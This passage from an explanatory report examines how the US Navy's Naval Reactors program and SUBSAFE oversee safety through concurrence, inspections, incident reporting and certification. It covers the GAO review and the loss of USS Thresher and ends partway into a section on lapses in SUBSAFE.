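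The team pointed out that each additional person who can veto a decision takes some authority, and with it some accountability, away from the project manager. If a project manager wants to replace a part, the safety authority blocks the replacement, and the old part fails, it is hard to hold the project manager responsible. The team concluded that responsibility would move up to the first person who supervises both of them.

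NR has the same problem in principle, but the two sides' first shared superior is usually close at hand. A disagreement between two sections goes straight to the director, who has technical training and has had a copy of the letter since the day it was written. In a large company or agency, the first shared superior may be an executive who cannot judge the technical argument. The round table would probably work badly there, because the executive could only guess or side with the person he trusted more.

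People at NR must try to agree, but one person decides when they fail, so the term "consensus", which NASA's team used for the round table, should be used with care for NR. A triangle would protect better against a director with bad judgment, because the safety authority could refuse. The investigators of the *Columbia* accident wanted more separation of this kind at NASA. They called for an independent technical authority and a truly independent safety organization, according to *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges* (2003).

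### Delay and deference

Each required concurrence can delay a letter. NASA's team published no figures on how long NR took to answer a recommendation, so the delay is hard to estimate. NR tracked every incoming letter that needed an answer, and project officers pressed for replies because their schedules depended on them. NR could act quickly in an emergency. In 2003, engineers spent about 36 hours assessing a problem with an electrical circuit, then restricted how ships could operate their plants while others worked overtime on a permanent repair. When time is short, NR sometimes chooses a more cautious course than it may need and relaxes it after further study.

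A slow process can also be a safety problem, because a ship may have to keep running with the old part until the letter about the new one goes out. Reviewers who receive many tissues may start to skim them, and a signature shows that a reviewer had the chance to object but not how carefully they read.

Deference to the director is a more serious risk. Bowman told Congress that all lines of decision-making run through the director (*2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). The director also interviews everyone who joins headquarters, can put any letter on hold, and settles every dispute that his staff cannot. According to a submariner's foreword to Duncan's history, Rickover professed to enjoy professional arguments, but people who didn't quickly grasp that he had the last word were likely to lose their jobs. An engineer working under such a director might well decide that a dissent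 was not worth writing.

Several parts of the process make dissent normal, which probably helps. The laboratories must commit to a position before they know what headquarters thinks, and authors write their letters before the director has commented. Bowman told NASA's team that he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision, and NR holds managers responsible for examining an issue critically even when everybody agrees. But NASA did not report how many dissents engineers had written or how often the director had sided with them, so it is hard to tell whether engineers dissent freely and whether their dissent changes decisions. Much also depends on the director's temperament, which the rules can't control.

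### Reviewers with the same training

Concurrence works best when reviewers make different mistakes. NR's reviewers come from different disciplines, and NR requires several kinds of safety analysis by different groups. But most headquarters engineers went through the same selection process and reactor school. If a specification contains a mistaken assumption that everyone learned at that school, a dozen reviewers may check a letter against the specification and all approve it.

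NASA's team rated reviewers' independence from 0, for a project manager's own checkers, to 5, for a body such as the General Accounting Office, which has separate funding and reporting lines. NR's safety section and the laboratories' safety committees rated 2. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated 4, but it reviews only new designs, so an ordinary change like the one in the invented sensor example would normally get no outside review. The team also noted that the most independent reviewers tend to know the least about current details. An outsider might question an assumption that everyone at NR shares but miss a problem that an NR engineer would spot immediately.

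The two laboratories used to offer a compromise, because their engineers knew the technology well but worked for different companies. In 2003 a Bechtel subsidiary ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls. For each new reactor, NR chose one laboratory to lead the design and had the other review it independently. The review mattered because headquarters did not normally recheck all of the laboratories' calculations in depth. When it wanted a thorough check, it could have one laboratory examine the other's work. Even then, NASA's team gave managers at the laboratory without the lead only a 1 for independence.

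Since then, NR has put both laboratories under a single contractor. Bechtel ran both until Fluor Marine Propulsion took over in October 2018, according to Leone's *Fluor Taking Over Naval Nuclear Laboratory Oct. 1, Under Big New Contracts*.

Public accounts do not show whether Bettis and Knolls still review each other's work as they did in 2003. They remain in different states, and engineers at one could still check the other's calculations. But one company now runs both and could settle a disagreement between them before headquarters heard of it. The rule that a recommendation must record dissenting views would guard against this if it now covers objections from either site. If the cross-check has weakened, headquarters would need to examine more of the calculations itself or find another reviewer who understands naval reactors, and few people outside the program do.

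## Inspection, examination and the reporting of small faults

Concurrence controls NR's decisions, and inspection shows whether the laboratories, shipyards and crews carry them out. In 2003 NASA described several layers of checking, and in May 2026 Mueller and colleagues listed much the same layers for radiation work. The people at each site check themselves first. NR staff who work at the site check them again, and senior engineers come from Washington to check both. A separate board examines ships' crews.

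Rickover thought copying any one part of his system would achieve little. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he recalled an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering trouble. The admiral asked for a copy of one NR procedure for identifying malfunctioning equipment, but it did not solve his problem.

### Field offices

NR had about 240 people in its field offices in 2003. Each of the two laboratories had about 70, roughly one for every 40 laboratory employees, and each shipyard had between 6 and 20. Senior headquarters engineers ran the field offices and often returned to top posts in Washington afterward. Because their next job depended on headquarters, they had little reason to go easy on a contractor, but they were also unlikely to question headquarters' views. Most of the field staff at the shipyards were naval officers who had earlier operated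 reactors as enlisted sailors.

Inspectors often arrive without warning, on any of the three daily shifts. According to the General Accounting Office's full report, GAO (1991), inspectors at Knolls visited two training reactors each week and watched each for three hours. They gave half a day's notice only when they needed staff to gather documents. Once a quarter they also monitored each reactor continuously for 36 hours. The longer watch gives a better idea of how people normally work because it covers several shifts, whereas a crew can stay on its best behavior for three hours.

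A field inspector at a shipyard or training reactor has *stop-work authority*, the power to halt an operation immediately for safety reasons. This is consistent with Rickover's rule that NR's representative must not tell a shipyard how to fix a problem, because the yard still has to find the remedy. Some of the site's own workers have a stronger version of this power. Mueller and colleagues report that radiation control technicians are "authorized and required" to stop anyone whose work practices could cause a radiological fault. Because stopping the work is a duty, a junior technician has to justify staying silent rather than justify interrupting a senior engineer.

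For less urgent faults, the inspector writes a deficiency report, and the manager of the activity has one week to say what will be done. At the laboratories, the field office must also approve the contractor's planned response to an audit finding, and it then checks that the contractor has carried it out.

NR could not keep an office at every factory that made its parts, so for its 30 to 35 critical suppliers it used inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, the Pentagon's contract monitor. NR handpicked the inspectors and gave them technical direction, and one of its field offices audited their work. The inspectors watched the most important manufacturing processes and checked that suppliers followed the approved procedures. Rickover had described the same principle in 1979, when he said that at many points in manufacturing an independent checker had to sign a statement that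 the supplier had completed the step properly.

### Grading a site's view of itself

Every two years, about 20 senior headquarters staff evaluate training, quality assurance, environmental protection, emergency preparedness and physical security at each nuclear shipyard and training site. The director presents the findings himself. Radiation controls are inspected at least once a year.

NR expects the person responsible for a requirement to join the team that audits it. A hired auditor with a checklist can tell whether welders follow a rule. If they don't, the engineer who wrote the rule can also see why, perhaps because nobody can reach the joint in the position the rule assumes. The audit can therefore find faults in the requirement as well as at the site.

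Each site must also write an honest assessment of its own weaknesses, and headquarters grades the assessment too. The field office comments on it and gives its own view of the site's performance. The visiting team then compares both accounts with what it finds.

Suppose a shipyard lists ten weaknesses and the inspectors find an eleventh, such as workers using gauges that are overdue for calibration. The yard gets one criticism for the gauges and another for having missed them, and NR then looks at how well the yard's managers can judge their own work. The second criticism gives a manager who knows about the gauges a reason to report them rather than hope the inspectors miss them. NR also gets some idea of how well the yard will monitor itself during the two years before the next visit.

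The team sorts its findings into major and minor. The site must formally close each major finding with headquarters and document how it resolved each minor one.

A weakness of this method is that managers can learn which faults the evaluators usually look for and write their assessments to match, or pad the list with harmless items. The field office makes this harder because its staff see the site every day. NASA did not publish any assessments or count how often they had missed something important, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the method works.

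### The yearly examination of a ship's crew

Sailors who run naval reactors take tests throughout their service. In 2003 most ships gave every nuclear operator a written examination at least monthly, and operators had to requalify every two years. The captain, the second-in-command and the engineer officer were exempt from requalifying, but they ran the training and taught many of the sessions. To qualify as engineer, officers must pass a comprehensive examination from headquarters, according to a Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program overview from Admiral John Richardson's time as director.

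A ship's crew writes its own monthly tests and could make them easy, and sailors have sometimes cheated on them (a later section covers those cases). The Navy therefore also sends an outside group, the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board, to conduct an *Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination* once a year. The board has four to seven members, including one or two senior officers who have commanded ships.

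The examination usually lasts two or three days. The board oversees written tests for the whole engineering department, reads the department's records and questions selected sailors in person. It also watches the crew practice responding to a "casualty", the Navy's word for a serious equipment failure or accident. These drills show whether sailors can use their knowledge together under pressure. The board looks at cleanliness, maintenance, everyday operation and whether sailors follow written procedures.

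The board also reads the ship's own reviews of events too small to report to headquarters. As with the shipyards, it wants to know whether the crew can find and fix its own mistakes. If a ship has no recorded faults, its crew might be excellent or might not be looking for them.

At the end of the examination, the board tells the captain the results and stresses the weaknesses. It reports directly to both the command responsible for the ship and NR headquarters, so neither can hide a poor result from the other. But the board examines crews against standards that NR's director sets, so reporting to both does not protect against a mistake in those standards.

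### Before a new reactor starts

The most formal checks come before a new reactor first goes *critical*, meaning that it sustains a nuclear chain reaction. NR divides the test program for a new plant into seven phases:

1. Inspectors compare the installed pipes, mountings and wiring with the design plans.
2. Testers calibrate instruments, check for strength and leaks, and run the fluid systems at minimum temperature and pressure.
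3. They test the operation of each system.
4. They test how the systems work together, raising temperatures and pressures and trying the safety devices.
5. Operators take the reactor critical and measure its physics and the chemistry of its coolant.
6. They finish calibrating the nuclear instruments, run the plant at various power levels and survey the radiation shielding.
7. The crew tests the propulsion plant at sea under the director's direct supervision.

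Testers compare their measurements with limits that engineers set beforehand, which makes it harder for a team under pressure to decide afterward that a poor result is good enough. The design laboratory or the shipyard drafts each test procedure, the other concurs, and NR approves it.

Four organizations share control of the tests through a Joint Test Group, led by the shipyard's chief test engineer. The other members are a representative of NR's local field office, a senior officer from the ship's crew, and a test engineer from the laboratory that designed the plant. All four must be qualified on that propulsion plant, and their decisions must be unanimous. The members, or the people their organizations assign to monitor the plant, can also stop an operation if conditions become unsafe.

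The director settles disputes at NR headquarters, so decisions there do not need to be unanimous. A veto makes more sense in the test group because its decisions are narrower. Its members work from procedures headquarters has already approved, and mostly decide whether the ship is ready for the next step and whether the results are acceptable. An unnecessary veto might delay work by days, but approving a step wrongly could damage a reactor.

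Before major steps such as first criticality, NR picks some critical components and traces their history to the lowest level. Its auditors ask who installed a valve, who inspected the work, where those people's training records are, and what tests the makers ran on that batch of metal. The answers have to come from *objective quality evidence*, meaning records of tests, materials and inspections, and not from someone's assurance that the part is fine. (The Navy's program against submarine flooding depends on the same kind of evidence.)

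A team from headquarters then examines the crew's knowledge. If the crew passes, the director must still personally authorize the reactor's first start. The director thus takes responsibility for the whole reactor, after many other people have signed for its parts.

Reactors returning from a refueling overhaul go through a similar sequence. Reviewers check the records against a list of prerequisites, and headquarters tests the crew again. Inspectors then look for damage that workers may have caused since the earlier checks. Finally, senior shipyard managers, the head of the local NR office and the captain walk through the plant together before the major test.

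### One fault from discovery to closure

GAO described a small event at one of NR's training reactors. A student assigned to clean and inspect some fuses removed the wrong ones. The plant briefly lost electrical power, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. The event had no safety consequences. NR's procedure for such events, as NASA recorded it in 2003, would go roughly as follows, although the questions and possible answers here are invented.

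Supervisors quickly gather the people involved for a meeting called a *critique*, which is meant to find facts, not to assign blame. They might ask the student which instructions he had, whether the labels on the fuses matched the drawing, and where the instructor was standing. They also agree on short-term fixes. For the most significant events, senior site managers then hold a separate meeting about root causes and long-term remedies.

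The investigators choose one or more of four categories of cause: procedures, material, personnel and design. The student's mistake belongs under personnel. But if two identical fuse panels sit side by side, the design also contributed. If the instructions named the fuse but not the panel, the procedure contributed too, and a missing label might count as a material fault. The categories discourage investigators from stopping at the person who made the final mistake.

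NR grades problems, from least to most serious, as *deficiencies*, *near misses* or *incidents*. Managers usually hold a formal review of a near miss, and headquarters gets involved in some. Headquarters is involved in every incident, and the ship's captain or the head of the facility must send a report directly to the director. The threshold for reporting is low. GAO reported that a worker's failure to carry a second, self-reading radiation meter led to an incident report, although his main meter showed no exposure.

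Headquarters engineers review each report, especially the site's plan to prevent a recurrence. Other sites receive a copy so they can look for the same problem. The site assigns the corrective action, tracks it to completion, and then evaluates whether it worked. For the fuses, this could mean checking several months later whether students still remove the wrong ones. People often skip this evaluation because they assume that completing the action solved the problem.

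The reporting procedure is stronger than some of the remedies it produced. GAO gave four examples of typical reports. Three involved student mistakes, and the recorded remedy for each was more training. That is reasonable at a training reactor, where people expect students to make mistakes. Elsewhere it could be a poor remedy, because retraining one person doesn't fix a confusing panel that the next person will use.

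Fact-finding without blame also fits awkwardly with Rickover's insistence that one must be able to point to the person responsible. NR can separate the critique from any later decision about someone's job, but participants know that their superiors will read what they say. How freely they talk probably depends on how their captain or manager has treated earlier mistakes, which no procedure can fully control.

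### The General Accounting Office's review

GAO's review is still the best outside evidence about NR's inspections. A House subcommittee asked for it after people alleged that workers at the Knolls laboratory and its sites had received too much radiation, and that reactor designs, asbestos handling and waste disposal there were unsafe. The chairman was also concerned that NR had historically received little outside oversight.

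GAO worked from January 1990 to February 1991 and had full access to NR's information. It wrote to more than 4,000 Knolls and subcontractor employees, inviting them to report problems to its Albany office in the evening or on weekends. It investigated specific allegations, took its own air samples and traced waste shipments from start to finish. A nuclear engineer on its staff examined the reactor designs.

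From January 1988 to December 1990, NR's field offices carried out 919 formal audits of environmental, health and safety work at the laboratories and their sites, or about six a week. Headquarters carried out another 28 in nearly the same period. The contractors also inspected themselves. At the Idaho site, they recorded 199 radiological deficiencies in one month of 1989 and corrected all of them. Every formal audit report GAO read listed deficiencies, nearly all of them minor.

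NR's nine land-based training reactors had also produced more than 12,000 incident reports since the program began. Over 247 reactor-years of operation, that averaged almost one report per reactor per week. GAO read over 1,700 of them, including every report since January 1988, every report about specific safety systems, and every report since 1983 that NR had rated as somewhat more significant. This selection was more likely to include serious events than a random sample of the same size. GAO typically found problems such as blown fuses, loose wires and procedural mistakes in training, and it found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel.

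In April 1991 GAO told a House panel that it had found "no significant deficiencies". GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991) adds in its summary that the reactors' safety measures were consistent with those required of commercial plants. GAO's full report that August made no recommendations.

The result counts strongly against the original allegations. It is weaker evidence about the Navy as a whole, because GAO looked at laboratories and land reactors but not at ships or shipyards. Its incident reports also came from NR's own files, which could not include unreported events. The invitation to employees partly covered that gap. Mueller and colleagues still cited the review in May 2026 as their main example of outside scrutiny.

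GAO also described a serious failure at the Kesselring site. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removed asbestos there under the direction of Knolls, and airborne fibers exceeded the federal exposure limit. An NR board found fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls had planned, performed and controlled asbestos work. Knolls then built new controls that copied its radiation controls as closely as possible. It already knew how to manage radioactive material well but had not applied that knowledge to asbestos, a less prominent hazard.

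### The limits of outside review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews NR's new designs but does not regulate NR. NR also asked the commission to look at some modifications to its training reactors. By law, NR is exempt from review by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees other Energy Department nuclear sites.

These reviews sometimes changed NR's plans. The commission once objected that a training reactor did not meet its criteria for radiation releases in an accident, and NR had the plant modified. A reactor in Idaho would have exceeded the limits at the site boundary in a hypothetical accident that released 15 percent of its fission products, but the commission accepted it because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate.

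Environmental regulators had more regular access. New York State inspected Knolls and Kesselring 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990 and found nothing reportable. In July 1990, Pennsylvania cited Bettis for groundwater pollution caused by its old disposal practices. These inspectors could find what had leaked out of a site, but their work did not show them how a crew ran a reactor.

NR does use outside knowledge. The Bettis laboratory reviewed 360 commission documents about commercial equipment between January 1988 and August 1990, and found 30 that applied to naval reactors. Outsiders have also observed NR's training, and in September 2002 the chairman of the commission's advisory committee wrote that the training of naval reactor operators was "highly effective". NR chose to print that remark in its own overview, so the remark is not a substitute for regular inspection.

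NR has many layers of oversight, but they are not fully independent, because field offices, headquarters inspectors and laboratory managers all answer to the same director. If a director came to accept a bad practice, the inspectors would probably stop reporting it as a fault, and 919 audits would be little more likely to catch it than one audit.

An outside regulator would help with this problem, though it would not guarantee safety. Three Mile Island had one at the time of its 1979 accident. A smaller step might be to let a few outsiders with security clearances join the evaluations of shipyards and ships. They could see the work as it happens, and NR would remain responsible for its reactors.

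### Do small faults lead to large accidents?

NR draws its three severity levels as a triangle, with many deficiencies at the base, fewer near misses and incidents above them, and a reactor accident at the top. It adapted the figure from H. W. Heinrich, an insurance company engineer who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. He concluded that preventing the small accidents would also prevent the large ones.

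NR teaches this to future captains in two talks. One instructor discusses megacuries of radioactivity, and another discusses picocuries, which are smaller by a factor of 10<sup>18</sup>. The lesson is that people who worry about picocuries will never have to deal with megacuries. NR therefore treats any radioactive contamination of a person's skin as a significant event.

The ratio of small to large accidents in Heinrich's triangle doesn't prove that preventing small accidents prevents large ones, because the two may have different causes. An office could prevent every paper cut without making a fire any less likely. Heinrich's original records are also unavailable, so critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have not been able to check his ratio.

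An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, although the refinery had a good record on ordinary injuries. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The low number of slips and falls was weak evidence that the refinery's equipment could contain dangerous materials.

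There is also evidence for Heinrich's link between minor and fatal accidents within the same workplace. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied safety records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and reported in 2018 that those with more low-severity injuries were more likely to have a death later. However, falling rock and moving vehicles cause both injuries and deaths in mines, so minor and fatal accidents there probably share more causes than they would at a refinery or a reactor.

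NR's version is stronger than a simple count of injuries because many of its reports concern the plant itself. NR relies on several barriers against an accident, including large safety margins, backup equipment and operators who can step in. A serious accident would require several of these to fail together. Suppose a plant has four independent barriers, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. All four would fail together one time in 100 million. If poor maintenance raised each failure rate to one in 20, no single change would look alarming, but all four would fail together one time in 160,000, which is 625 times as often.

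Real barriers are not fully independent, since one careless maintenance team may work on all four. This dependence makes small faults more informative in one way, because the same carelessness that leaves a label missing could also leave a valve closed. It also means the calculation overstates the plant's safety. A fault's severity also differs from its relevance to an accident. A loose wire in a protection circuit may have no consequences today and still remove a barrier. A worker's missing second radiation meter is evidence about discipline, but says very little about whether the reactor could overheat.

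Reporting everything also takes time, and managers who have to answer 199 deficiencies in a month may give the important ones too little thought. Duncan illustrates the danger by describing minor problems that people knew about but nobody connected until they had become serious. Grading faults helps only if someone also looks for patterns among the low-grade ones.

NR's own history can't settle the argument, because NR has had no reactor accidents to compare with its counts of small faults and has repeatedly widened its definition of an incident. A better test would be to check whether ships that do poorly in their yearly examinations later have more near misses involving the reactor plant, but only the Navy has the records to try this.

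## Certifying submarines against flooding after the loss of the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians. She was the first of a class designed to dive to 1,300 feet, nearly twice as deep as earlier American submarines, and she had just spent nine months at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for repairs and changes. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) describes her crew as experienced and respected, and reports that the shipyard's managers and workers considered her their best work. Her builders and crew cared about their work, but nobody had properly tested most of the joints in her pipes.

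### What the inquiry found

The court concluded that a pipe between two and five inches wide had probably failed in the engine room. Seawater then shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to rise.

*Thresher*'s pipes had more than 3,000 large silver-brazed joints, which workers make by melting a silver alloy into the gap between two pipes. A good brazed joint is as strong as a weld, but a bad one can look sound and pass a pressure test. In 1960 a five-inch joint failed on another submarine, USS *Barbel*, at about 650 feet. By early 1962 the Navy had an ultrasonic test that could find poorly bonded joints. That August the Bureau of Ships told the Portsmouth yard that the matter was urgent and ordered it to keep at least one ultrasonic team on *Thresher* throughout her stay and to test as many joints as possible.

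The yard tested the old joints only where doing so would not delay the ship. By November 29 the team had tested 145 and rejected 13.8 percent. Testing more would have meant stripping insulation from the pipes, and on December 4 the managers decided against it. They told *Thresher*'s captain, but neither the Bureau nor anyone above him in the fleet learned of the test results or the decision. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the admiral then in charge of the Navy's submarine safety requirements extended the rejection rate to the whole ship and estimated that more than 400 joints may have been substandard. This estimate is rough because the team had tested the joints that were easiest to reach.

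The managers had reasons for their confidence. According to a 2021 analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, many senior officers believed that a joint was sound if it had survived more than 40 dives to full depth, explosive shock trials and a pressure test. Ultrasonic testing was also still experimental and not well understood, according to the U.S. Navy's history site. But the same yard had recently tested 322 joints on USS *Skipjack* and rejected 22.5 percent. It had not reported that result to the Bureau either. When the court asked whether the *Skipjack* figures had worried the yard's managers about *Thresher*, Captain John Guerry, a shipyard officer, said he did not believe so.

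Guerry also explained why the team had tested fewer joints on *Thresher* than on *Skipjack*. Workers had kept no record of which joint was which on *Skipjack*, but on *Thresher* they had to identify each one, and he admitted that they let the paperwork bog them down. The court also struggled to work out which seawater systems had passed a pressure test, and the yard had no standard way of recording in one place which parts workers had removed. Brazers and inspectors often fixed bad joints on the spot without reporting them, so managers could not tell how often the process failed. The court found that the yard was using some specifications "as goals rather than requirements".

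Nobody had tested whether the ballast system could empty the tanks at full depth. The court ordered a long blow on a sister ship, USS *Tinosa*, at the pier. Ice formed on strainers in the air lines and blocked them within about thirty seconds. In a drill a few days before sailing, *Thresher*'s crew had taken twenty minutes to isolate a leak, and they probably had less than ten in the accident.

In two years, Portsmouth had increased its quality assurance staff from 152 to 243 people and more than doubled its spending on the work. But the extra inspectors didn't help with joints that managers had decided not to inspect. The court blamed no individual. It also found that no organization at any level of the Navy had sole responsibility for submarine safety, which by Rickover's reasoning would mean that nobody had been responsible.

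### Naval Reactors' part in the loss

After a one-inch brazed joint failed on *Thresher* in May 1961, Rickover required welding in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. His authority covered only the reactor plant, so the submarine's other seawater pipes were held to a different standard.

NR's own procedures may have contributed to the loss. After an automatic shutdown, the crew had to cut off steam to the engine room, which stopped the main engines. Rickover testified that a reactor held enough heat after a shutdown to drive a submarine to the surface. According to a 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article, he had approved a procedure for using this heat on one missile submarine, USS *George Washington*, but on no others. After the loss, the Navy approved it for the whole nuclear submarine force. The reactor probably worked as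 designed, but the court listed inadequate procedures for dealing with a loss of reactor power among the probable causes.

The article also disputes the court's main theory. A rescue ship escorting *Thresher* heard air rushing into the tanks and later the hull collapsing, but it did not hear major flooding. An acoustics expert who had briefed the court found no sign of major flooding in the recordings. On this account, smaller leaks had made the submarine too heavy, and she sank after losing power for some other reason. The public could not examine the evidence properly until 2020, when a lawsuit forced the Navy to start releasing the records. The dispute matters less to the Navy's response, because its new rules covered both keeping water out and getting back to the surface.

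### How certification works

In June 1963 the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program for certifying that submarines can resist flooding and recover from it, and it issued the certification rules that December. Sullivan stresses that the program has no other purpose. Other organizations are responsible for fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not cover whether a submarine can carry out its mission.

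Engineers start by drawing a boundary around every structure, system and component that keeps water out or helps the submarine recover from flooding. The boundary includes the hull, seawater pipes and the air system that empties the ballast tanks. Each class of submarine has books of diagrams showing the boundary, so a worker can check whether a particular valve is inside it.

Everything inside the boundary needs certification in its design, material, fabrication and testing. The evidence must be objective quality evidence, which NASA (2002), in an earlier report from its exchange with the Navy, defines as a statement of fact about quality based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. For a welded pipe, this might include the record of the metal's composition, the welder's signed form, the X-ray result and the pressure test. Without these records the Navy will not certify the pipe,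 "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", in Sullivan's words. A perfect weld with no paperwork therefore fails. That seems wasteful, but an inspector at Portsmouth in 1963 could not have told a perfect joint from a bad one by looking at it or by asking the people who made it. (The method relies on honest records, and a later section covers steel tests that a supplier falsified.)

The submarine then has to pass through several steps before it can operate without restrictions:

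1. The organization that did the work and the government office supervising it each state formally that the work complies.
2. Auditors check a planned sample of the records and of the installed equipment.
3. The program manager, who runs the construction or overhaul, collects the required documents against a checklist. The technical authority and the SUBSAFE office review them.
4. A senior official examines the whole package, confirms that everyone required has concurred, discusses any dissent, and decides whether the ship may begin sea trials.
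5. After the trials, officials review the submarine again before they allow unrestricted operations.

A later repair could undo a certification unnoticed, so any work that could change a certified part goes through *re-entry control*. If a shipyard has to replace a seawater valve two years after certification, for example, someone must authorize the job in writing and specify the standards the new valve has to meet. The people who do the work and test it sign for what they did. The yard can close the job and treat the area as certified again only after an independent reviewer confirms that the records are complete.

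Because parts also wear out when nobody touches them, submarines have a set of cards that specify the method, interval and acceptance limit for periodic inspections. If a submarine does not meet these requirements, the Navy can forbid it to dive unless headquarters grants a waiver.

In *certification audits*, auditors examine one submarine after construction or a major overhaul. In *functional audits*, they examine an organization's policies and practices and watch people work. They audit private shipyards, Navy yards, engineering offices, the fleet and the headquarters that runs the program.

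### Three authorities instead of one director

At Portsmouth in 1962, the same managers had to finish the ship on time and decide whether untested joints were acceptable, and nobody outside the yard checked their decision. SUBSAFE divides these jobs among three parts of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. Eccles, a retired rear admiral, calls this a "balanced separation of authorities" in *A Culture of Safety* (2014).

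The program manager controls cost and schedule and must make sure the submarine complies, but cannot loosen a requirement. The technical authority decides what is acceptable. It gives named experts formal warrants for particular subjects, and they must identify the risk before they approve any departure from a requirement. For example, if the technical authority accepted two designs for a pipe fitting and rejected a third, the program manager could pick the cheaper of the two but could not use the third, even if the submarine were late. The SUBSAFE office runs the program and audits whether people have followed the rules. Any of the three can stop a certification until someone resolves the problem.

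NASA's 2002 team also noted that the SUBSAFE office was fairly safe from budget cuts because a submarine cannot operate without certification.

The three authorities were not fully separate in 2003. When a submarine finished a major overhaul, the head of the undersea warfare directorate certified it. The program manager for submarines in service, the SUBSAFE office and the representative of the technical authority all belonged to that directorate. A separate engineering directorate, then under Sullivan, made the final decisions on technical requirements. Certifying new submarines was formally the job of a different official, but in late 2002 one admiral held both posts. The three authorities could still check one another, but a forceful superior might have influenced more than one of them.

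NR keeps all three jobs under its director, whose own staff manage the projects, own the requirements and check compliance. For flooding, NASA's 2002 chart of submarine hazards lists separate offices for technical authority and compliance, but for reactor accidents it lists NR for both. Thomas Beckett, then NR's deputy director, told a federal safety board in 2003 that his office had "clear and total responsibility" for its mission, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's transcript.

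SUBSAFE's separation of authority protects the requirements from a manager who is short of time, even a very persuasive one. It also spreads responsibility among more people, whereas NR leaves it with one director and so has less protection if he is wrong. Separation probably matters more where the person in charge has a delivery date to meet and will change jobs in a few years. NR's director serves eight years and must dispose of the reactors as well as build them, so he has less to gain from a quick delivery.

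Both systems now cover every American nuclear submarine, and they guard against different dangers, so the safety record can't show which arrangement is better. NASA later tried to adopt the separated model, as another section describes.

### Submarine losses before and after 1963

Sullivan gives the usual figures: the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat from 1915 to 1963, about one every three years, the last of them *Thresher*. It has since lost one more, USS *Scorpion*, in May 1968, with 99 men. In June 2023, WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster in Virginia, still counted only that one later loss. The Navy has never lost a submarine that had SUBSAFE certification.

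The 16 losses had very different causes. The table below lists the ships named in *SUBSAFE* (Lloyd, 2006), a NASA official's presentation, with causes from *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), a list by the director of the Navy's history office.

| Cause | Submarines lost, 1915–1963 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or ramming | *F-1*, *O-5*, *S-51*, *S-4*, *S-26*, *R-19*, *Stickleback* | 7 |
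| Running aground | *H-1* | 1 |
| Fire and battery explosion | *Cochino* | 1 |
| Flooding, hull failure or unknown | *F-4*, *S-5*, *Squalus*, *O-9*, *R-12*, *S-28*, *Thresher* | 7 |

SUBSAFE could not have prevented most of the nine losses in the first three rows. The fairer baseline is about seven losses in 48 years, some in primitive boats and two unexplained. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines to accidents, and only *Thresher* clearly belongs in the last row, so losses of this kind had become rare before the program began. One loss in 18 years would suggest about three more in the next 60, but one event is too few for a reliable estimate.

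The count also depends on which submarines are included. *R-19* was in British service when she sank. The list includes a submarine that ran aground in 1920 but leaves out four that ran aground during the Second World War. For the years after 1963, it leaves out USS *Guitarro*, which flooded and sank at a shipyard pier in 1969 before she was finished. It also leaves out USS *Chopper*, a diesel submarine that lost power that year and plunged until her bow reached 1,011 feet, though her limit was 400. She returned to port, but the Navy retired her because of the damage.

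*Scorpion* is the hardest case. She had not been through SUBSAFE certification. According to the defense news site 19FortyFive, operational demands led the Navy to give her a shortened overhaul in 1967 instead. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. He may be right, since the first court of inquiry listed a torpedo accident first among the possibilities. But Cox reports that neither the court nor the group that later studied the wreck reached a firm conclusion, so the Navy cannot be sure. Leaving her out of the record of certified submarines is accurate, but her loss still counts against the Navy's decision to let an uncertified submarine go to sea five years after *Thresher*.

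At the same time, the Navy restricted diving depths, replaced brazed joints with welded ones, and added an emergency system that sends air to the ballast tanks by a shorter route. It also rewrote emergency procedures and retired its diesel submarines, which spent much more time than nuclear ones on the surface, where many of the collisions happened. SUBSAFE drove some of these changes, but a simple before-and-after count can't separate the effect of better hardware from that of signatures and audits.

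There is some evidence that submarines became safer partly for reasons other than SUBSAFE. *A 60-year statistical assessment* found that sinkings fell from 0.92 a year per 500 submarines in 1946–1974 to 0.31 in 1975–2005. Because the United States lost no submarine at sea in the later period, those figures probably include other navies. If so, losses fell by two-thirds in a group that included many submarines outside SUBSAFE. The American record is still better, and the program aims directly at the failures that the court found, so it very likely helped, though how much is unknown.

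### Lapses in the program and the yearly training

SUBSAFE has fallen short at least twice. In 1969 the Navy considered letting USS *Queenfish* run for an extra year before her overhaul, so it tested her first. According to Lloyd, the results were surprisingly poor and indicated that the existing controls were too weak. The Navy had been certifying submarines for about five years without checking closely enough how they aged. It then introduced the cards for periodic inspection.

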